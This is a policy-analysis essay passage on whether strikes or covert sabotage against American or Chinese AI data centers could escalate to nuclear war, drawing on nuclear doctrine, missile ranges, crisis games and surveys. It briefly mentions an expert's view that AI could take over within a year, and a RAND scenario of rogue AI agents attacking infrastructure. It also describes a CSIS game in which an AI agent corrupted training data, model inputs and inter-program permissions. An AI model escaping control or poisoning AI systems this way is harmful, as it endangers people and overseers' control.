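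On that schedule, a small monthly risk of war has little time to add up. If the project needed three more years, a monthly risk of 2% would be enough to persuade a government with a critical risk of 50%. The monthly risk would have to reach 5.6% if the project needed one more year, and 11% if it needed six months. A confrontation with an 11% monthly chance of nuclear war would be an acute crisis, much more like the Cuban missile crisis than a long campaign of sabotage.

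The attacker also needs time before it can apply any pressure. It has to recognize the danger, agree at home on what to do, start with the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder and give its rival time to respond. If that took six months and the project needed nine, only three months of the project would remain when the threat became serious. Mazarr makes the related argument that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so the threat of sabotage gives that state a reason to hurry.

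By delaying a project, a strike could prolong the period in which the confrontation might escalate. If the risk of escalation is 2% a month, the total risk over a project's last six months is about 11%. If a strike adds a year and the confrontation continues throughout, the total rises to about 30%. Strikes that fail to prevent superintelligence could therefore still help a strategy of shared risk, although both governments would have to live with the danger for eighteen months.

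The forecasts have been unstable. An earlier update by Kokotajlo and his co-authors put superintelligence at about 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The methods in the November update give dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report about one company.

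Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli accepts much of METR's evidence about AI research but denies that it shows superintelligence is near, because the need to gather data in other fields could still hold AI back.

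Tadepalli's objection doesn't entirely rule out Mazarr's view that superintelligence will come through many small steps, at different times in different fields. In a slow transition, a monthly risk of war would add up over years, but there might never be a moment alarming enough to justify starting the confrontation. Mazarr noted in February that most reports described Chinese officials as seeing the competition as gradual. They may think differently after November, but if they don't, Beijing has little reason to risk a war over American data centers.

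If China accepts the shorter timelines, it may prefer theft to an attack. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model, if an American company built one soon. Delaney points out that China would still have far fewer chips to run it on, so theft might not close the gap. But theft could begin at once, would destroy nothing and would be much less likely to start a war than an attack on dozens of sites.

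## An attack on American or Chinese data centers and the nuclear thresholds

In the Gulf and in Ukraine, only one side had nuclear weapons. The United States and China could each destroy the other, so an attack by either on the other's data centers could create the danger Schelling described. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, discussed such an attack in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

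### What Stokes proposed

Stokes assumes that AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks) exists or soon will, and asks how the United States and China would compete over it. One of his nine recommendations is that officials hold an exercise to work out what might justify American action against a Chinese AGI project and what form it should take, though his summary doesn't mention bombing. He also wants the United States to open a diplomatic channel with China on AI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China develops it first.

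Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing in the body of his report that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," but also that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Stokes adds that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. In the French summary, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

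He went a little further at an online event on 3 September, saying the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such an attack, according to Guancha's *"Reckless in the Extreme": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026). He wants officials to study options that include preventive strikes, carried out before China has AGI.

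Stokes asked the government to study whether and when strikes on Chinese AI data centers might make sense. Several headlines overstated this. TechRadar's headline for an article by Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented a call for planning as a call for bombing. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), made a similar mistake. Planning still matters, because officials who have already chosen targets and weapons can attack sooner, and Beijing may notice the preparations.

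William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that any strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers over what they might do. Hartung is right about the risk, but he doesn't explain how a shooting war would become a nuclear one.

Guancha, a Chinese news site, conceded that a think tank's report isn't American policy, but complained that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. In Kankan News' *AI Expert: Reckless Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows America Is Anxious* (2026), the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao denied that AGI resembles a nuclear weapon and compared it to the internet, as a foundation for nearly all future technology. Beijing may not share these views.

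Stokes's scenario also requires a Chinese breakthrough, since the United States currently leads by some months. For now, China has more reason to attack, though the United States is better able to do so.

### What would make a data center strategic

Whether an attack on data centers risks nuclear escalation depends partly on what the victim thinks it has lost. Governments make nuclear threats to protect things they can't do without. Until recently data centers were just commercial buildings, but in December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In the war against Iran, American forces then used an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud. Leaders who think AI will decide which country dominates may come to value the sites that train the best models as much as they value missile factories.

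Peng's comparison makes an attack look more dangerous, although he meant it as an argument for calm. If AGI is a foundation for everything else, a country that loses its data centers loses much more than a weapons program.

But calling something strategic doesn't commit a government to defending it with nuclear weapons. Russia has lost refineries, bombers and about a tenth of its data center capacity to Ukrainian drones, and it replied with conventional weapons each time. A single data center is also a small part of what either the United States or China owns. An American president seems very unlikely to start a nuclear war over the loss of one data center in Texas, even a very large one.

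The objection is weaker if the attacker destroys dozens of sites. The victim might then reasonably conclude that the attacker meant to settle the whole rivalry by force. Kinetic strikes on that scale would also kill people and would probably require attacks on air defenses. The victim would then be in a major war and might no longer be mainly concerned with the value of the chips.

### What American policy leaves open

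The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances," which could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. Its examples included attacks on "civilian population or infrastructure" and on the command and warning systems of the nuclear forces. A Chinese attack that destroyed American data centers could fit the first example, and one that also disabled a warning network would fit the second.

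President Biden's 2022 review dropped that list but kept the phrase "extreme circumstances." It said that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of other high-consequence, strategic-level attacks. It ruled out using them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that assurance doesn't cover China. Neither review binds President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and can change the policy at any time.

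American policy has allowed a nuclear response to a severe enough non-nuclear attack without committing to one, so an attacker has to guess how severe an attack must be. A night raid that killed six guards at a remote site probably wouldn't qualify, but a campaign that blacked out several cities might.

The president could also respond without nuclear weapons, for example by using bombers and submarines to hit Chinese data centers, naval bases or ports, whereas any nuclear attack on China would invite a nuclear reply. Vague wording in an old document would therefore not be nearly enough to make an American president start a nuclear war over data centers. The vagueness might still make Beijing more cautious, but that would deter an attack on American data centers rather than help the attack coerce Washington.

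### China's promise not to go first

After its first nuclear test in October 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances, and it has repeated the promise many times since. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to conventional strikes on data centers, no matter how many the United States destroyed.

Foreign analysts have long argued about possible exceptions. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for China's missile force, describes situations in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear threats. These include conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, major dams, or the capital and other important cities, as well as a losing war that endangers national survival. The textbook predates the AI boom and doesn't mention data centers. But a Chinese officer who saw a large computing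 site as similar to a major dam, because a whole region depends on it, could find some support in that passage.

The political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel think passages like this describe warnings China might give, rather than plans to use nuclear weapons first. They also report that Chinese experts disagree about whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would release it from its no-first-use promise. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if American precision weapons hit its territory in a war over Taiwan. Officials called this his personal opinion. When a Chinese defense white paper left out the promise in 2013, James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that the policy might be changing, but Beijing said it wasn't.

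China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first was easier to believe when it had a small arsenal and kept most warheads apart from their missiles, as it did for decades, because those forces were poorly suited to a surprise attack. It has since built roughly 300 missile silos in its northern and western deserts, and the Pentagon thinks it is preparing its forces to launch missiles as soon as they detect an incoming nuclear attack.

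A government that sincerely promises not to use nuclear weapons first can still launch on warning, and if the warning is wrong, it will have used them first by mistake. This is probably the most plausible way for an attack on Chinese data centers to lead to nuclear use, because frightened officers could mistake incoming conventional weapons for nuclear ones without anyone in Beijing abandoning the no-first-use policy.

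China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first may also make the shared risk of nuclear war less effective for coercing China. Cunningham and Fravel found in 2019 that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, but were fairly confident that a conventional war wouldn't become nuclear. Leaders who share that confidence would have little reason to give up an AI project to avoid nuclear escalation. The danger could still be real, and the United States would then be exposed to it without gaining leverage over China.

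### Weapons and networks with two jobs

Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) explains how such mistakes might happen. The same satellites, radars and communication links often support both nuclear and conventional forces. If one side attacked them only to win a conventional battle, the other might think a nuclear attack was about to follow. It might also fear that it would soon be unable to detect an attack or order a reply. Acton calls this entanglement dangerous partly because the attacker may not realize what it has hit.

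Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads cause a similar problem. The best-known example is China's DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometers and can reach Guam. If China threatened to hit American bases with DF-26s after losing some data centers, American forces might try to destroy the launchers first. They might destroy nuclear missiles even if they meant to destroy only conventional ones. Chinese leaders would then have to consider whether the United States had begun to destroy their nuclear forces.

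The DF-26 can't reach the American mainland, however. Delaney lists missile strikes among the ways China might stop an American AI project, but few of China's missiles have the range to carry one out. Among those that the Pentagon thinks can carry a conventional warhead, the DF-27 has the longest range, at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. The distances below are straight lines over the earth's surface from Harbin, a city in northeastern China.

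| Data center area | Distance from Harbin | Could a DF-27 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quincy, Washington | about 7,800 km | Barely, at maximum range |
| Abilene, Texas | about 10,200 km | No |
| Ashburn, Virginia | about 10,300 km | No |

Texas and Virginia are more than 9,000 kilometers from even China's eastern tip. To hit data centers there from its own territory, China would need a missile of intercontinental range, the class that would carry its nuclear warheads to the United States. The Pentagon has said that China may be exploring a conventional missile of that range, but American satellites could not show at launch whether the warhead was conventional or nuclear. The president would have about half an hour to decide how to respond before it arrived.

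Congress has taken this problem seriously with American missiles. In the 2000s, the Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress refused to fund the plan, largely because it feared Russia might mistake a conventional Trident for a nuclear one.

But the president could wait to learn what had exploded before launching anything, because a few incoming missiles couldn't destroy the American submarines at sea. China would also have good reasons not to fire intercontinental missiles at Virginia. It could instead send saboteurs, or smuggle in drones as Ukraine did near Russia's bomber bases, and neither would look like the start of a nuclear war. Entanglement through China's long-range missiles is a real danger, but mostly if China uses them for such a strike, and they are about the worst weapon it could choose.

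### Flying toward the silos

An American attack on China might be harder to make safe. China has encouraged companies to build data centers in its northern and western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, and it built its new missile silos in the same part of the country. In Inner Mongolia, a large group of data centers at Horinger is only a few hundred kilometers east of a field of missile silos near Ordos. Officers watching American aircraft or cruise missiles cross northern China would have little time to work out whether they were heading for the data centers or the silos.

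An American strike on data centers in Inner Mongolia using B-2 bombers would look alarming to China even if the data centers were purely commercial. The B-2 can carry nuclear or conventional bombs. To get it there safely, American forces would probably attack radars and command posts along the way, and some of these might also serve China's missile force.

The United States could reduce this danger by firing a few conventional cruise missiles from submarines, avoiding air defenses, and telephoning Beijing while the missiles were in flight. Its current Tomahawk cruise missiles carry only conventional warheads, though the Navy is developing a different nuclear-armed cruise missile. A small raid on one site near the coast might therefore carry very little nuclear risk. But it would leave most of China's compute intact, and stopping an AI program by force is so hard because there are so many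 targets.

Chinese leaders who thought a first strike had begun would also be more tempted than American leaders to launch early. China's arsenal is smaller, its submarines are noisier, and it has less experience with early warning. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024, and only some of those could survive a well-planned first strike and reach the United States.

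### When the army rents space in the cloud

Some American data centers are also near nuclear forces. Google has a very large site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 kilometers from Offutt Air Force Base, the headquarters of the command that runs American nuclear forces. A missile that missed Google's buildings by that distance could hit one of the most sensitive targets in the country. A base near Cheyenne, Wyoming, where companies have built data centers and plan much larger ones, operates 150 nuclear missiles.

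A data center's software connections to military systems are harder to assess. The Pentagon's cloud contract covers secret as well as ordinary work, so an attack on a cloud company could interrupt military planning, logistics or intelligence. The attacked country's commanders might lose several services at once and not know for an hour whether an accident, a hacker or a missile was responsible.

There is no public evidence that orders to launch nuclear weapons pass through commercial data centers. The armed forces have strong reasons to keep nuclear communications on separate, sturdier systems, and they would have backups. A power cut at a data center in Iowa, for example, wouldn't stop a submarine from launching. On the available evidence, an attack on shared clouds is more likely to cause confusion in a crisis than to make either country lose control of its nuclear weapons.

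Covert sabotage avoids most of these problems. Chinese hackers could spoil the training of an American model without launching a missile, and the company may never learn whether sabotage or its own bugs caused the failure. An attack that nobody can attribute is unlikely to cause nuclear retaliation. But Acton warned in 2020 that a government that finds an intruder in a military network may not know whether the intruder came to spy or to disable the network. Hackers who enter a commercial cloud to reach an AI laboratory could create the same uncertainty if the cloud also has military customers. The risk is probably small unless the two countries are already in a crisis.

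### The fear of losing the power to retaliate

The other danger is that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will end mutual deterrence between states with second-strike forces. AGI might help a country track a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, shoot down the warheads that survive a first strike, or hack the systems that carry launch orders.

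A government that expected this would have reason to act before its rival's AI was ready. It might attack data centers, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. It might also move its missiles more often, prepare to launch on warning, or let commanders in the field launch if they lost contact with the capital. These precautions would make its forces harder to disarm but easier to launch by mistake, so they could raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody attacked a data center.

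But the rival would need almost perfect weapons to be safe from retaliation. Suppose a country had 100 warheads able to reach its rival, and AI gave the rival a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survived would be only about 0.6%. At 99% per warhead, the chance would rise to 37%, so the rival would still probably lose at least one city. It would need about 99.3% per warhead for an even chance of escaping retaliation.

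These figures are reassuring only if the warheads fail independently. One successful attack on the command system could prevent all 100 from launching, which is perhaps the best reason to worry about AI that is very good at hacking. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, however, argues that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia had every reason to try in Ukraine, and that even AGI would have no reliable way into a computer that is physically cut off from other networks. AGI could therefore be much better than people at cyberwar without leaving an enemy defenseless.

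Stokes is skeptical for a broader reason. He argues that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into useful weapons, wealth or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. New submarine detectors, for example, have to be deployed at sea. The November 2026 forecasts predict that AIs will become very capable researchers sooner, but they don't show how quickly anyone could build and test a system that finds every submarine.

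A second-strike force is therefore unlikely to become useless soon after a rival builds AGI. But leaders would act on what they feared, and neither side could easily prove that its AI was harmless. Even if an American president sincerely promised not to use AI against China's nuclear forces, Chinese planners would still have to consider that a successor might break the promise.

This fear makes the attacker in a confrontation over data centers more willing to strike, because letting the rival finish looks disastrous. It also makes the target less willing to stop, because the attacker might then finish first and threaten the target's own second-strike nuclear force. The target's critical risk therefore rises, perhaps to nearly 100%.

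### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, researchers at RAND, have examined when a race to AGI might lead to a preventive attack. In their framework, which resembles the one scholars use for older preventive wars, leaders are more likely to attack if they expect AGI to cause a large and lasting shift in power, think an attack could prevent that shift, and consider the likely consequences tolerable. They also compare an attack with other choices, such as catching up, stealing the technology or reaching an agreement.

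For China, the doubtful condition is whether an attack would work. Chinese leaders might greatly fear American AI and still hold back because they could neither destroy enough compute nor survive the war that followed. The United States could destroy more, but because it is ahead, it is doubtful at present that it would fear Chinese AI enough to attack. A sudden Chinese breakthrough would change that, but Stokes also notes that AGI may not arrive at a single, visible moment. If it comes gradually, Washington might never be sure that it had to act immediately.

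The conditions can also offset one another. The risk of nuclear war discourages an attack, but a government convinced that it will soon lose its second-strike force may accept that risk.

Racing and deterrence could both make leaders more willing to attack. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a country's rival fear permanent defeat, which gives the rival a reason to risk war first. To deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, each side must prepare attacks that the other may find hard to tell from preparations for war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing isn't a safe alternative to deterrence, and that cooperating to slow down is better than either.

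The argument that the risk would rise is convincing, but it doesn't establish by how much. A small increase from a very low level might be worth accepting to prevent a worse outcome. The argument does show that a government can't escape the nuclear danger just by promising to win quickly, because its rival has the most reason to attack in the months before that win.

### Who would be more frightened

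Strikes would expose both the attacker and the target to nuclear danger, but the attacker could avoid it more easily, by not attacking. The target would face the danger only after the strikes had begun, and could escape it only if stopping its AI project would make it safer.

This example uses the invented payoffs from earlier. The target gains 10 if its project succeeds, loses 40 if the project fails or the target gives way, and loses 90 in a war. The attacker loses 40 if the project succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 90 in a war. A strike cuts the project's chance of success from 100% to 50% and leaves a 40% risk of nuclear war if the target persists.

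| If the target gives way, the risk of war is | Value to the target of persisting | Value to the target of giving way | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -45 | -40 | Gives way |
| 20% | -45 | -50 | Persists |

The danger is 40% in both rows, yet it coerces the target only in the first. The attacker's choice also depends on whether it expects the target to give way. If it expects the target to persist, attacking is worth -48 and letting the project succeed is worth -40, so it would do better not to attack. In the first row, where the target should give way, even a one in six chance of a concession would justify the attack. A large nuclear risk that compliance would only halve could therefore deter the attacker without coercing the target.

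How much of the risk would end if the victim stopped its AI project depends on the source of the risk. If the danger was that the victim would retaliate for the next strike, stopping the project could end the strikes and most of the danger. But any danger from damaged radars and command posts would last until they were repaired. Forces on high alert wouldn't stand down as soon as a company switched off its chips, and in 1969 China's most frantic alert came after it had agreed to talk. Chinese or American leaders would also have to trust that the attacker wasn't using the pause to prepare another attack.

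Compliance could worsen China's fear of losing its second-strike force. If China closed its largest training sites while American companies kept theirs running, it would escape immediate bombing but let the United States pull ahead in AI, the outcome it feared most. To reduce both dangers, the United States would have to offer limits on its own AI and some way for China to check them. Stokes notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. That channel might someday carry such an offer, but Chinese leaders would have much less reason to believe it after American missiles had hit Inner Mongolia.

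## What crisis games and surveys show about escalation

No two nuclear-armed countries have fought over AI. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Researchers therefore put people in invented crises and record what they do. In a crisis game, players take the roles of officials and argue about how to respond, often for a few hours. In a survey experiment, each respondent reads one version of a short scenario, and the researchers compare answers across versions. Both methods can help show which features of an attack make people want to hit back, but neither can give the probability of a nuclear war.

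### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of disruption caused by advanced AI. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen players meet for two hours, often playing the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack of unknown origin has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

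Before they learned this, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, because Washington could hardly mobilize against Beijing and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

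A team that blamed China might have sent forces toward Taiwan over an attack China didn't make. That is close to the kind of accident Schelling had in mind. Apparent sabotage of data centers at a tense moment could cause a similar accident if a criminal gang or a software fault was responsible. But the players saw the danger, and asked for faster ways to identify an attacker and for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

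In other cyber crisis games, players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was behind an attack, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action." This hesitation suggests that covert sabotage is safer for the attacker than an open strike, at least at first.

But RAND's players became more aggressive and more willing to take disruptive preventive steps when they didn't know whether further attacks were coming. Secrecy therefore probably protects an attacker less as a campaign goes on. Spoiling a single training run might meet a slow and confused response, but spoiling one every month gives investigators more evidence and gives the victim good reason to expect another attack.

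RAND also ran a scenario about the race itself, called Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize six runs in another report titled *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for the government's support.

In the exercise Predd and colleagues describe, players who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that could destabilize relations with China in a crisis. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI to humanity would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. These preferences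 fit Burdette and Demelash's framework for preventive attacks. Some players wanted to counter China's progress, but that could mean anything from export controls to sabotage, so the exercise is weak evidence that anyone would bomb a data center. It is better evidence that belief in a decisive advantage makes officials hurry, which makes mistakes more likely.

### The same damage by hacking or by force

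In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment that compared Americans' support for retaliation after attacks that did the same harm by different means. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of covert attacks, summarizes the result as showing that the public is less likely to support retaliation against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects. This suggests that ruining a data center with malware would anger people less than ruining it with a missile.

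The reason isn't clear. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that other researchers have found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism, so it can't simply be that cyberattacks don't frighten people. Scale also seems to matter, since Americans generally favor retaliating in kind but become more willing to escalate as deaths and economic losses mount. That may be why RAND's players were ready to call a cyberattack that had killed 26 people an act of war. Malware that corrupts a training run should meet with more restraint, both because it is a cyberattack and because it kills nobody. There would be much less restraint if the malware disabled the cooling and started a fatal fire.

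An example with invented numbers illustrates how this restraint would affect a strategy of shared risk. Suppose that a victim retaliates by force after 60% of missile strikes on its data centers but only 20% of cyberattacks that do the same damage, and that each retaliation carries a 5% risk of ending in nuclear war. A missile strike then carries a 3% risk of nuclear war and a cyberattack 1%. In the earlier example, a government whose project had only a 10% chance of success would accept up to a 9% risk. If the risks were independent, the attacker would need four missile strikes or ten cyberattacks to exceed that limit. Each cyberattack is less risky, but an attacker trying to frighten its rival would need many more of them, which would give the rival longer to finish the project or find the malware.

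Kreps and Schneider seem to have drawn a similar lesson for policy. The Washington Post reported that they were fairly positive about the first Trump administration's plan to hack adversaries more actively, as long as it aimed to disable the infrastructure used for attacks (denial) rather than to deter attackers. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen were less optimistic in a Cato Institute study that the Post also covered. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they wrote. If the same is true of attacks on AI projects, hacking them is fairly unlikely to provoke retaliation, but it can work only through the damage it does.

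Jensen and Valeriano have also run survey experiments that offered people many ways to respond to a military crisis. Most of those who chose a cyber option used it to calm the conflict. The Atlantic Council essay warns policymakers not to count on this, because no pair of nuclear-armed peers has tried it. The respondents were also reacting to an existing crisis, whereas a government that hacked its rival's most important AI project without provocation would be starting one, and its rival would have no reason to see the attack as restraint.

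### Teams that could hack a rival's nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a far more dangerous use of hacking through crisis games with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival of equal strength. The game had a milder crisis and a more intense one.

The researchers gave some teams a way to hack the network that controls the rival's nuclear weapons, told others that their own network was vulnerable, did both for some, and did neither for the rest. Besides nuclear use, they recorded several steps that make it more likely: putting nuclear forces on alert, letting lower-level commanders launch (predelegation), automating the launch, and attacking the rival's nuclear forces (a counterforce campaign).

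The researchers compared three predictions: players who feared for their own network might strike first while they still could, uncertainty about what hacking could do might make everyone cautious, or players might become overconfident in their own hacking and attack more aggressively.

The results best supported the third prediction. Vulnerability created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in the ability to hack the rival led to the riskiest behavior, including aggressive counterforce campaigns and nuclear alerts. Vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by relying on predelegation or automation, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

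The same hacking skills would cause less alarm when aimed at an AI data center than at a nuclear command network. The finding about overconfidence may still carry over, because it concerns the attacker's state of mind. A government that was sure its malware would cripple a rival's AI project might plan a bigger campaign around it, and be surprised when the rival recovered from backups. Such an attacker might also rush. Schneider and colleagues cite Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's argument that a secret way into a network is useful only until the owner finds it, so the attacker is tempted to combine it with conventional military threats before it stops working.

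The victims' behavior is closer to Schelling's mechanism. If a government found hackers in its AI laboratories and feared they were in its military networks too, it might loosen control over its nuclear weapons. An accident could then more easily start a war that nobody had chosen. This danger would be hard to use for coercion, because the victim's leaders would have to recognize that their own precautions had made them less safe, and the players seem to have thought such precautions made them safer. Halting the AI project also wouldn't remove the danger unless the government took back the launch authority it had delegated.

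A later article, *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, argues that the structure of a network determines much of the risk. Highly centralized command or data-processing nodes are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement make inadvertent escalation more likely. This complicates the advice to disperse AI data centers. If a military depended on a few enormous sites, spreading the work among many would remove some tempting targets. But if the dispersed sites also served commercial customers and were linked in ways that few people understood, an attack on one might affect systems the attacker did not mean to hit.

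### Attacks on AI in recent games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, has run a game in which an AI agent played China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent concentrated on the contractors that move supplies for the American military. While the American side tried to defend many systems, the agent attacked AI-enabled logistics software that nobody had defended, targeting training data, model inputs, and the permissions that let one program act on another. It had moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the information people use to make decisions.

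This is covert sabotage of AI already in use, not of a project to build more powerful AI. If its software scheduled cargo badly, the American side would lose time and supplies. As with Stuxnet, the American side would feel no pressure to concede while the sabotage stayed hidden. The risk of a serious mistake might still grow, since a commander who trusted false data could misjudge what the enemy was doing.

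CSIS also hosted a game in July 2026 in which members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Attacks on data centers might well come during such a conflict, and, as in Ukraine, most of the danger would come from the war itself.

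The crisis games that Abecassis described, in which mutual sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either, are a closer match for MAIM's lower rungs.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a mathematical game, without human players. When the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or misaligned AI, the two countries can have reason to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread. This supports the earlier point that a rival may accept a joint halt more readily than a one-sided demand, but only if leaders see those dangers as shared.

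### What the players didn't have to lose

Schneider and colleagues quote Schelling, who knew crisis games well, as recalling that players came to see the game as "either real or as one that could be real." But no player could lose a real city, and it's hard to say which way this biases the results. Players may take risks they would never take with real lives, or they may stay calm because nobody they know has died. If Pauly and McDermott are right that fear, anger and humiliation produce much of the danger in a nuclear crisis, games probably miss a good deal of that danger.

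A scenario's design can also partly determine the result. War on the Rocks published an account in September 2026 of games in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states avoided war, and avoided it again after the designers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. For the next run, the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. A player with that instruction isn't free to decide that the dispute isn't worth the risk, and researchers studying coercion need to observe that decision.

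Games of this size also provide little evidence about rare events. If one crisis in a hundred ended in nuclear war, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing none in 115 independent crises. It is therefore hard to tell from the games whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%, a difference that would matter a great deal over a long campaign. The games are more useful for comparing conditions, but only roughly. If the 115 teams were split evenly among the four conditions, each would have had about 29 teams, and a gap of 25 percentage points between two conditions could still be due to chance.

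RAND's exercises are much smaller. According to the published breakdown, the four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Eleven of the officials played in the same run. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends only after they have done enough runs. Girven, also writing for RAND, describes the games as a way to practice for crises and get feedback on policy. They are better suited to that than to predicting what a president would do.

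Surveys have more participants than crisis games, but the respondents don't decide whether a country escalates. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research suggesting that public support can encourage a government to fight and public opposition can hold it back. This matters most for an open strike, because the public would know about it. If hackers secretly ruined a training run, voters might never find out, and a few officials who knew more than any survey respondent would decide how to respond. For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) ran survey experiments in which American military cadets considered deniable attacks. Cadets are somewhat closer to those officials because they know more about the use of force than most voters do, though they are still decades away from advising a president.

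Nearly all of this evidence about retaliation also comes from Americans, so it bears more directly on how Washington would respond to an attack on data centers in Virginia than on how Beijing would respond to one in Inner Mongolia. China's leaders don't face elections, and they may not share the American public's view that hacking is a lesser kind of attack. An American government that relied on that view when planning to sabotage a Chinese project would be guessing at how China's leaders would react.
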